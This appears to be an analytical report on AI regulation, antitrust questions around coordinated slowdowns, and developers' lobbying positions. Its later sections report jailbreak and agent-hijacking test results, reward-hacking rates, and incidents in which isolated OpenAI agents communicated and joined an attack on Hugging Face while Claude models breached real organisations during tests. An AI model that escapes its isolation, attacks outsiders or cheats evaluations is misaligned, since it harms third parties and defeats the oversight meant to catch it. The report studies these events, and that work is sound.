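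A safety justification might not hold up in court. When an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, the Supreme Court called the argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic about catastrophic AI risks, but a company's lawyers would still have to consider the possibility of years of litigation and damages of three times the harm. The companies also have no official guidance. The Biden administration withdrew the federal guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* reports that regulators collected comments on new ones until May 2026 without issuing any.

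On 23 July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a bill to change this. *A bill to establish the applicability of antitrust laws* (wtfvote.us, 2026) lists it as S. 5105, sent to the Judiciary Committee. The sponsors presented it mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage. In *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Senator Jim Banks's office, 2026), a Google executive welcomes "clear rules of the road to share threat intelligence", and most of the other supporters also talk about sharing information.

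The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would go further by also letting companies agree to delay or limit the development, training, testing, use or release of AI, if their only purpose is to reduce certain security risks. These risks include AI that improves itself in a way likely to cause a loss of control. The companies would have to notify the Justice Department beforehand but would not need its approval. If sued, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that any other purpose was insubstantial.

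The bill would protect competition less than its sponsors' summary implies. The sponsors say it explicitly prohibits price-fixing, monopolisation and boycotts, but in the text that list limits only the clause on sharing information, not the clause on delays. A secret deal on prices would still be illegal, because the delay clause covers only delays and limits. Companies that proved their purpose, though, could keep the exemption even if their slowdown also strengthened their position. The Attorney General could stop the slowdown by showing that it was likely to increase security risks overall, but not by showing only that it harmed customers. The notice would also be exempt from public disclosure, so customers and smaller competitors might never learn what the companies had agreed.

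The bill would not force anyone to slow down. A startup or a reluctant competitor could ignore the agreement and take customers from the companies that joined it, so a voluntary slowdown is a poor way to hurt rivals that stay out. AI Central describes the subtler danger that a company helping to set a shared safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model clears it.

PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that Amodei had asked for a narrow antitrust exemption and that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies objected. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said he would be "deeply suspicious" of such requests and that they sounded like "moat digging", according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. OpenAI's Chris Lehane replied that the three companies needed no exemption for their current safety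 talks, which he compared to safety cooperation between airlines. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* notes that these talks did not appear to cover a broader agreement to slow development, which would be harder to defend. It also cites a Bloomberg report that the Banks–Schiff bill had been added to the annual defence bill.

Amodei's November essay answers the cartel charge better by asking Congress to impose the waiting period. Felstead points out that companies obeying a law are not conspiring. An official would also set the length of the wait, so the companies could not extend it to suit themselves. But a compulsory wait for every covered developer would still preserve the leader's four-month advantage over the follower, just as a private agreement would. Le Pogam, the startup founder, complains instead that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and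 none on aligning the officials who would control it.

### Who has slowed down

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error, were still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also cites, as a second reason for caution, early evidence that its Astra model might have reached the company's "critical" level of hacking ability. In September, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted Pachocki as saying that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

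Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the new one. But the delay appears in the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October, where a false statement would carry legal risk, so even Tech Trenches believes that something moved. Anthropic still released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading. It has since paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

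Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the November essay. Investors might have thought the delay would cost little, or expected the proposed law to help the company. The rise might also have had nothing to do with the essay, because MSCI was adding the company to its share indexes that day and many funds had to buy its shares.

Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and says that the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents. Logan Kilpatrick of Google had said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement". Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI released new versions of Astra and Sol in November. These releases are weak evidence of the current pace of training, since the companies may have finished training the models months earlier. But the releases do show that Hassabis's and Altman's support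 for a slowdown had not stopped their companies from competing for customers.

The problem Amodei described, that a company holding back alone falls behind, is usually called a prisoner's dilemma, as in the headline of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A developer that believes this should support a binding rule and keep racing until it passes, but a developer that only wanted to look responsible would do the same. Anthropic's delay is therefore better evidence of sincerity than any company's endorsement of the essay, and its strength as evidence depends on how much Anthropic gave up by delaying.

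### Too weak to cost much

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, thinks the delay set capabilities back very little. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates how long each measure would delay the full automation of AI research and the automation of nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
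|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Wait of 14 days, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

He estimates that delaying one pretraining run by six weeks has an effect of only 2 to 3 days, though he suspects this is slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, so Anthropic can start the run in January with better methods. These estimates are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty. The estimate for the longer wait also generously assumes that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

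Amodei called the same six weeks very substantial. Both men could be right, because Lifland is estimating when dangerous abilities arrive and Amodei is comparing the delay with a commercial lead of a few months. Anthropic could lose important customers to Google in six weeks even if the delay barely changed when AI research becomes automated.

Häggström considers the 14-day offer almost indescribably inadequate. He assumes for the sake of argument that self-improving AI needs six more generations of Claude to reach the dangerous stage, in which case the waits would total 84 days. He had earlier compared the September plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, but now thinks slowing to 85 would have been a fairer comparison. Mowshowitz makes a related complaint about Amodei's "race to the top", in which Anthropic stays near the front so that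 others will copy its precautions. He believes that those precautions are woefully inadequate and that copying them therefore doesn't make up for the extra speed.

Lifland wants developers to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an international slowdown, because he thinks making the risk very small would take many years. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. Lifland's pause would slow Anthropic's growth much more than a 90-day wait would. But if it stopped every developer at its current level, it would keep them in the same order for years, and Anthropic could keep selling the models it already had.

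## How developers acted when a bill would have bound them

A developer risks little by calling for strict regulation that Congress seems unlikely to pass. A bill close to a vote is a harder test of that support, because the developer may soon have to obey it. Legislatures in Europe and the United States have considered several such bills since 2022, and developers' letters to lawmakers show which duties they tried to remove.

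### OpenAI and the EU AI Act

Three OpenAI employees met European Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022. The draft AI Act imposed strict duties on "high-risk" systems, and OpenAI worried that legislators would put general-purpose models in that category. In September it sent officials a seven-page white paper. Perrigo (2023) obtained the document through freedom of information requests and described it in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. OpenAI argued that its language model GPT-3 was not high-risk by itself, although customers could use it in high-risk ways. It asked legislators to drop an amendment covering systems whose text or images people might mistake for human work. It also wanted exemptions for tasks such as drafting job descriptions, and permission to make urgent safety updates without waiting for an official assessment.

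The version of the AI Act the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and gave developers of "foundation models" a shorter list of duties. Microsoft and Google had lobbied for similar changes, so it is hard to know how much OpenAI influenced the result. Parliament's version later changed, and the final Act has heavier duties for models above 10²⁵ FLOP.

Sam Altman asked the US Senate in May 2023 to require licences for AI models. Later that month he said OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, then withdrew the threat. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now told Perrigo that OpenAI boasted about its safety measures but refused to accept them as a legal minimum. The two positions are not strictly contradictory, because the licences Altman proposed would have applied to models above a high threshold of ability, and OpenAI wrote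 the white paper before it released ChatGPT. But OpenAI welcomed a rule that would mostly affect future models and resisted one that would have covered products it was already selling.

Microsoft and Google wanted the strictest duties to fall on companies that use a model for a risky purpose, rather than on the often larger companies that build it. Under that approach, a recruitment startup using GPT-3 would have paid for compliance work that OpenAI avoided. The costs shift to a developer's customers, so a comparison of developers with their rivals would not show this.

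### The letters on SB 1047

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered any company that trained a model with more than $100 million worth of computation. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it that February, and the state Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta could all expect it to cover them.

Google told lawmakers that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Meta complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Meta had a particular reason to object, because people had downloaded its Llama models more than 300 million times and the bill's duties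 extended to copies it didn't control. It would also have had more work to do than the other three companies, because it was the only one without a published safety framework at the time.

Other opponents spoke for small companies. More than 130 startup founders signed a letter warning that the bill's vague language could "kill California tech". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that the bill would create "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles for a competitive industry". The threshold exempted nearly all startups, so the better argument was that they would lose free software they relied on if the bill made Meta less willing to publish its models. Ion Stoica, a co-founder of the AI company Databricks, predicted that if the bill passed, foreign open models would overtake American ones within a year. The bill failed, but Chinese developers still went on to publish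 leading open-weight models.

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter of 21 August, arguing that Congress, not the states, should regulate frontier models because they affect national security. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill" (quoted in Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). That is slightly unfair, because OpenAI did object to giving state agencies responsibility for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, though not to any particular test or safeguard. It also listed three federal bills it supported. As OpenAI described them, they would back the federal AI Safety Institute, give researchers more resources and improve AI education, and none would have required OpenAI to do anything.

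Elon Musk supported the bill, as JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024) notes. The bill would have covered his company xAI once it trained a large enough model. Like Meta, xAI had not yet published a safety framework, so the bill would probably have required more new work from xAI than from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. However, Musk gave his support in a post on X, which committed him to nothing, and he was suing OpenAI at the time.

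### What Anthropic asked California to change

Anthropic (2024) told the legislature on 23 July that it did not support SB 1047 in its current form. It objected mainly to "pre-harm enforcement", which would let the state sue a developer over inadequate precautions before anyone had suffered harm. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, and said that applying its own policy to its first product launch had uncovered many ambiguities.

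Under Anthropic's alternative, developers would have to publish a safety protocol but could decide what to put in it. The state could act before any harm occurred only if a developer had no protocol, failed to follow the one it had, lied about it or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. If a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if somebody else had misused the model.

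Wiener amended the bill in August and said he had taken Anthropic's concerns into account, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024).

| Anthropic's request, July 2024 | Result in August | Who stood to gain from the request |
|---|---|---|
| Abolish the planned Frontier Model Division | Granted, but some of its powers went to another agency | Every covered developer |
| Limit enforcement before harm | Partly granted; the attorney general could still seek court orders | Every covered developer |
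| Allow 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours | Not granted | Every covered developer |
| Narrow the protection for whistleblowers | Not granted | Every covered developer |
| Drop identity checks on large cloud customers | Not granted | Cloud companies, including Google and Microsoft |

Most of these requests would have lowered the cost of compliance for every covered developer, so Anthropic seems to have wanted to lighten its own burden more than to add to its rivals'. The request about identity checks would even have helped two competitors, though one of them, Google, also supplies Anthropic with computing power.

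Two of Anthropic's other requests weaken the charge that it was trying to burden startups. It wanted to let a state agency raise the threshold over time, which would have exempted more companies. It also wanted to treat a fine-tuned model as a new one only if the fine-tuning cost at least $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever was higher. However, Anthropic also wanted to delete a section on uniform prices for computing power and AI models. It called the section unrelated to catastrophes, but the section might have helped small customers, who cannot negotiate discounts.

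Erickson complained that Amodei ignored liability in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic had called liability the core of its plan in its July 2024 letter, but that liability covered only catastrophes. A developer with a good protocol would also have been less likely to face it, and Anthropic had reason to think its own protocol was good.

On 21 August, the day OpenAI declared its opposition, Amodei wrote to Newsom. In the letter, Anthropic (2024) placed the amended bill about halfway between the original and the version it wanted. Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but "we are not certain of this". He called the burden feasible for companies like Anthropic and did not ask Newsom to sign the bill. Anthropic had moved from refusing its support to cautious approval after the legislature weakened the bill.

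The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 49 votes to 15. Newsom (2024) vetoed it on 29 September, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could create a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Taken literally, his argument supports regulating some of the small companies that the bill's opponents said they were protecting. He also said there was a problem to solve, and appointed a group of experts to recommend a new approach.

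### The moratorium and SB 53

In May 2025, before California had passed another bill, the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on states enforcing most AI laws. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists acting for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to keep the moratorium. OpenAI had already asked the White House in March for relief from state AI bills, in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Amodei opposed the moratorium in the New York Times, calling it too blunt, and proposed a national transparency standard instead. The Senate removed the moratorium from the bill by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July.

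Amodei opposed the moratorium even though it would have protected Anthropic from state laws too. But Anthropic already did much of what the states were likely to demand, so it had less to gain from the moratorium than a company like Meta, whose safety framework was only months old.

Wiener's second bill, SB 53, mostly required developers to disclose what they were doing. In a press release published by the California State Senate, he presented it as turning voluntary commitments by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into law. Legislators still narrowed it considerably to satisfy its opponents, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025).

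| Provision of SB 53 | Earlier version | Version of 5 September 2025 | Who gained from the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue that makes a developer "large" | $100 million | $500 million | Developers between the two figures |
| Independent audits | From 2030 | None | Every large developer |
| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million | Every large developer |
| Risk assessments of models used internally | Public | Confidential summary for the state | Every large developer |
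| Power to change who is covered | Attorney general | Legislature, with yearly advice | Hard to predict |

Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill on 8 September, three days after these amendments. KQED reported that it was the first large AI company to do so. Anthropic said the duties would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed, and that without these duties labs might disclose less to compete.

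This looks like a company waiting until a bill would place almost no burden on it, but a company that preferred to read the final text before endorsing it would act the same way. Anthropic did not get everything it wanted. It said regulators should be able to update the rules, a power the legislature had just taken from the attorney general, and that developers should have to publish more detail about their tests. The higher revenue threshold did not help Anthropic, whose revenue was far above both figures, but it exempted smaller rivals from the fuller duties.

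OpenAI proposed another way to limit the burden in an August 2025 letter to Newsom. It asked California to treat a developer as complying with state requirements if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all qualified but Meta apparently did not, so the plan could have left Meta with duties that its main competitors avoided. The plan would also have prevented duplicate regulation, which was OpenAI's stated reason for it.

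In 2024, opponents of SB 1047 said that compliance costs could cripple startups. A year later, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which has Google and Meta as members, complained that SB 53 left out smaller developers of dangerous models. They wanted the law to "focus on model risk, not developer size". Newsom's experts had also warned against relying on size, so the argument has merit. But accepting it would have extended the law to the large companies' smaller rivals. Anthropic disagreed with the trade groups on this point and praised the exemption for startups.

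Newsom signed SB 53 that September. Meta then called it a positive step, and OpenAI welcomed the clauses that let California accept equivalent federal rules.

### New York and Illinois

The first version of New York's RAISE Act, which passed the legislature in June 2025, set much higher fines than California's SB 53. Jack Clark said then that Anthropic had not taken a position, and he worried that the bill might hurt smaller companies. One of the bill's sponsors replied that he had designed it to exempt those companies. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December after agreeing on amendments that cut the fines and brought the text closer to SB 53. OpenAI and Anthropic then publicly welcomed it. In his June 2026 essay, Amodei listed RAISE, SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 among the laws Anthropic had helped to pass.

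The Illinois law is an exception to the pattern of developers supporting bills only after legislators weaken them. In California, legislators proposed adding audits to SB 1047, to begin in 2028, according to an earlier analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They later added audits to SB 53 as well, then removed them to satisfy opponents. Illinois kept its audits, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both supported its law. OpenAI did so before the governor signed it. In July, Lehane praised Illinois for adding independent verification to what California had begun.

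SB 315 is also the best example of Anthropic backing a rule that may burden it more than its rivals, because the audits are hardest on developers with detailed safety commitments like Anthropic's. The extra expense is probably trivial for a company its size.

By 2026, OpenAI had changed its view of state laws. In its 2024 letter, it told California to concentrate on matters such as deepfakes and bias in hiring, and to leave frontier safety to the federal government. In his 2026 post, Lehane instead urged states to copy each other's frontier safety laws. In 2024, OpenAI could still hope that no state would pass a frontier safety law. Once California had passed one, the realistic choice was between similar state laws and conflicting ones, and similar laws were cheaper for OpenAI to comply with.

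### The positions side by side

All the bills in this table except the moratorium would have placed duties on the four companies once they had models above the relevant thresholds.

| Measure and outcome | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, adopted 2024 | Not known | Lobbied to keep its models out of the high-risk group | Lobbied for lighter duties on large providers | Not known |
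| SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | Refused support, then cautiously approved after amendments | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed |
| Ten-year moratorium, rejected 2025 | Opposed | Had asked for relief from state laws | Lobbyists reportedly in favour | Lobbyists reportedly in favour |
| SB 53, signed 2025 | Endorsed after amendments | Asked for compliance through other agreements | Trade group sought changes | Trade group sought changes; praised it once signed |
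| RAISE, signed 2025 | Had reservations; welcomed the amended law | Welcomed the amended law | Not known | Not known |
| SB 315, signed 2026 | Says it helped pass it | Asked Congress to build on it | Not known | Not known |

Anthropic was more willing than the other three to accept binding rules, but it did not publicly back SB 1047, SB 53 or RAISE until legislators had weakened them. Amodei says that in 2023 and 2024 nobody understood the risks well enough to write detailed rules, so a premature law might have imposed pointless work and missed the real dangers. He now thinks the risks are clear enough for the government to block releases, which goes much further than the enforcement before harm that Anthropic resisted in 2024.

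The old letters partly support Amodei. In August 2024, he told Newsom that prescriptive rules might make sense in "as little as 2-3 years", and mentioned aerospace as an industry where they worked. Twenty-two months later, he called for regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. He had therefore raised the possibility of stricter rules before Anthropic was ahead.

Anthropic's position on thresholds is less consistent. In 2024, it wanted the state to be able to raise the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. When it endorsed SB 53, it called the same figure an acceptable starting point that might miss some powerful models. In June 2026, it proposed 10²⁵. Training became more efficient in those two years, but Anthropic also grew much larger.

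### Campaign money

Developers and their investors also spend money on elections, mostly through political action committees (PACs), some of which can raise unlimited sums. These were the main commitments reported by early 2026.

| Group | Amount | Main source | What it wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $125 million raised in 2025 | Andreessen Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife | One national policy in place of differing state laws |
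| Meta's own PACs | $65 million planned | Meta | State politicians who favour light regulation of AI |
| Public First Action | $20 million received in February 2026 | Anthropic | Safety and transparency rules; no preemption without a strong federal standard |

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress, as its first target. Weeks later, OpenAI welcomed the Act while its president, Brockman, was helping to fund the campaign against Bores. Brockman gives money as an individual, so this does not prove that OpenAI's statement was insincere. Joe Lonsdale, the Anthropic investor who warned of an oligopoly controlling AI policy, also backs Leading the Future.

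The cost of complying with existing laws can't explain sums this large. Rinehart's highest rough estimate of the cost of complying with an early version of the RAISE Act was about $1.1 million for one developer in the first year. Leading the Future's $125 million is more than a hundred times that. Its donors probably care more about the laws that states might pass next, especially on liability, and about discouraging other politicians from writing them.

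Anthropic's $20 million was 0.2% of its 2025 revenue and four times the price of Erickson's hypothetical audit. Amodei said in June 2026 that Anthropic intended to give "substantial financial backing" to its proposals on model testing and job losses as well. The company is therefore paying to promote rules that would bind it, including a power to block its own releases. A company trying to handicap its competitors might spend the same money, but it would have little reason to include that power unless it expected its own models to pass the tests.

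## When the burden falls on rivals for good reason, and other ways the test misleads

A developer may expect its models to pass a compulsory test because it has made them safer than its competitors' models. The competitors will then pay the most to comply, which is how a sound safety rule ought to work. When a city requires factories to filter their smoke, a factory that already does so pays nothing and a dirtier one has to buy a filter, but this difference in cost is not evidence that the law is unfair.

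### Burden in proportion to risk

A burden that falls entirely on one firm can be justified if each firm's burden is in proportion to the risk it adds. Suppose two developers each receive 10,000 requests a year for help with serious crimes. The careful one refuses 98% of them and answers 200, while the careless one refuses 60% and answers 4,000. A new law requires every developer to refuse at least 98%. The careful developer already complies and pays nothing, while the careless one pays $40 million for better filters. Those filters prevent 3,800 of the two firms' 4,200 harmful answers, at a cost of about $10,500 each.

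The law might also require a particular kind of filter, which the careful developer happens to use. The careless developer could have reached 98% with another kind, so it would spend an extra $30 million without preventing any more harm. That clause deserves suspicion, as does one that makes a tiny firm spend $2 million on filters for a model too weak to help a criminal. One bill can contain all three clauses, so an analyst has to check them separately.

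Nobody can count the harmful answers from real developers' models this precisely. The risk depends on what a model can do and how well its developer controls its use, and there is some independent evidence on both.

### Tests of Chinese and open-weight models

On 30 September 2025, CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When the testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The testers also tried to hijack agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer) by inserting malicious instructions into their work. Agents running on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents running on leading American models. In these simulated tests, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords.

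These differences are large enough to justify a rule that burdens DeepSeek more than it does OpenAI or Anthropic. But CAISI belongs to a government that treats DeepSeek as an opponent, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as a contest between American AI and "adversary AI". Lambert and Brand (2025) also found in *Latest open artifacts (#15)* that CAISI had scored DeepSeek far too low on a popular coding test because it ran the model through weak software. That mistake made DeepSeek look less capable and therefore, if anything, less dangerous, and it doesn't explain the jailbreak results.

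Later tests were less one-sided. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers an open-weight model from a Beijing company. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it, and it refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building a working attack on flawed software, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

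For these safety tests, CAISI used the American models as the public gets them, including any filters that run on the developer's servers. It downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it without such filters, as a business hosting its own copy would. The test fairly measures what that business gets, but Z.ai's own service might be safer. It also understates what a criminal who removed the model's refusals could do.

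*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 report from Britain's AI Security Institute, compares the hacking abilities of two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with those of closed models. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models released four months earlier. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. For most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

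One attempt on the network cost about $85 with either of two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The simulated network had no defenders watching for intruders, so success there doesn't mean a model could break into a well-run bank. The institute thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it didn't tune its methods for them.

Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It reached step 17 of the same attack on average and finished it once in ten attempts. The strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the best of them finished six or seven times out of ten. On another test, with 41 flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser, Kimi never became able to run arbitrary code. The strongest American models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. Kimi's safeguards did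 not stop it from attempting any of this work.

The testers had switched off the American developers' extra filters to see the most dangerous things the models could do. The public can't normally switch them off. A closed model from Anthropic or OpenAI is therefore more dangerous if its safeguards fail, while an open model is weaker but its users can remove its safeguards. Which kind of model adds more risk depends partly on how many of the flaws defenders fix before open models catch up.

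In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) used the British results to warn that the "lawless openly diffused frontier" was closing in on the controllable one. He is a founder of Anthropic, which sells only closed models. UK AISI also warned that defenders have little time, but credited open models with benefits such as privacy and some kinds of safety research.

### Ratings of developers' safety practices

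The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, grades the developers themselves. For its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. They relied on public documents, test results and a survey of the companies. The final grades are averages on a four-point scale.

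Anthropic came first in the 2026 AI Safety Index with 2.66, a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, according to eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). Meta was fourth. Three companies failed: xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, which came last. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index* gives scores of 0.65 for xAI and 0.47 for DeepSeek. Z.ai and Alibaba, the other two Chinese companies, finished above xAI, so the ranking doesn't simply divide American companies from Chinese ones.

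The institute found that Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba had not published a full safety framework, so a law requiring one would burden them more than Anthropic. On these grades, that looks reasonable. But the experts gave no company more than a C− for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. If they are right, adequate rules would place a considerable burden on Anthropic too. A rule that added nothing to Anthropic's burden would be suspect for that reason, however much it burdened Anthropic's rivals.

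The index has several weaknesses. The experts chose their own weights for the indicators, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. A company can also score well and still have an accident. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the institute, was an early investor in Anthropic, although the experts criticised Anthropic for weakening its pledge to pause.

Tests of behaviour produce a different ranking. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published a tracker covering 17 benchmarks. One measures reward hacking, in which a model cheats to get a high score without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and two Claude models 4.1%. In UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, the two highest reported rates belong to closed models, Grok 4.7 from Musk's company at 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%. Several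 open-weight models also did badly, but their rates were lower.

Open models were generally easier to hijack. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with attackers compromising it 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, compared with 94.3% for an open Nvidia model. Gray Swan developed some separate safety tests with Nvidia, but Nvidia's model still did poorly here.

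A rule against hijacking would therefore burden Nvidia more than Google, and a rule against reward hacking could burden Google more, but neither result would be evidence of favouritism.

How much a developer discloses about a model is separate from whether it publishes the weights. In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and three other institutions, IBM scored 95 out of 100 and xAI scored 14, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). IBM publishes the weights of its Granite models, but DeepSeek also publishes weights and scored poorly. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored in the middle. On this evidence, IBM would have less trouble complying with a disclosure law than the companies asking for one.

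### Accidents at the leading companies

The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, just before a summer of security incidents involving the companies at the top of its ranking. METR's August investigation found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages during the July test. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic then disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). One of the models, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

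No comparable accident at DeepSeek, Moonshot or Mistral is publicly known. This is weak evidence that they are safer, because they might not detect or disclose one. But their models were less capable of such attacks, if Kimi K3's results are a guide. The incidents show that a company can have the best safety grade in the industry and still put outsiders at risk, because it has the most dangerous models and runs many of them as agents.

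Filters that stop customers from misusing Claude don't protect against an Anthropic test that escapes onto the internet. Proportionate rules would therefore burden different companies for different dangers. Requirements for secure testing, inspectors inside the company and caution in automating research should burden Anthropic, OpenAI and Google the most. Requirements to test a model before publishing its weights should fall on Moonshot, DeepSeek and Mistral, and more heavily as their models improve. Amodei has asked for both kinds of requirements.

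The American government's restrictions in 2026 fell mainly on the leading developers of closed models. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77* that OpenAI did not release GPT-5.6 to the public until 9 July. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights later that month without waiting for American permission.

Revenue thresholds can also let off a rival that adds substantial risk. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. Z.ai's revenue was only $105 million in 2025, although it has doubled every year since 2022. If it keeps doubling, Z.ai will first pass $500 million in 2028, and California's fuller duties could not apply to it until 2029. Investors valued the company at $65 billion in July 2026, so it could surely afford to write a safety framework before then. (Anthropic's own proposal would cover Z.ai sooner if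 it spent more than $1 billion a year on research.)

### Proposals from people who sell no models

Comparing a developer's proposed rule with one written by experts who have nothing to sell could help show whether the developer shaped it to suit itself. The August 2026 blueprint from ARI is one candidate for that comparison, and it agrees with Anthropic's plan on a lot. Both plans combine a computing threshold with a financial one, so both leave out ordinary startups. Both also call for published safety frameworks, test results with each release and regular risk reports. Neither would let compliance protect a developer from lawsuits.

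Anthropic's June framework and ARI's plan differ mainly in how much freedom they leave the covered companies. Anthropic's framework would let each developer decide what its own safety framework contains. Under ARI's plan, a federal regulator would set minimum standards and could not later accept a lower margin of safety. Government examiners would inspect every developer, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks. If a developer and the government disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, the developer would have to halt until they settled the matter.

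| | Anthropic's June framework and Amodei's November essay | ARI's blueprint | Sanders–Casar bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks developers | Independent evaluators, some inside the companies | Government examiners, with licensed private ones possibly added later | Left to future federal rules |
| Using new models to build better ones | A wait of 60 to 90 days | No set wait; reports every quarter and after major changes | A pause in advanced development until federal rules are in place |
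| AI beyond human control | Tests and safety levels a developer must meet first | Standards a developer must meet, with emergency powers to halt work | A permanent ban on superintelligent AI |

OpenAI's blueprint would not let CAISI block a release, which makes it milder than ARI's on the most important point. Amodei's waiting period is stricter than anything ARI proposes for automated research. But all of these plans are mild compared with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar introduced in September 2026. The act would take away the products that frontier developers most hope to sell.

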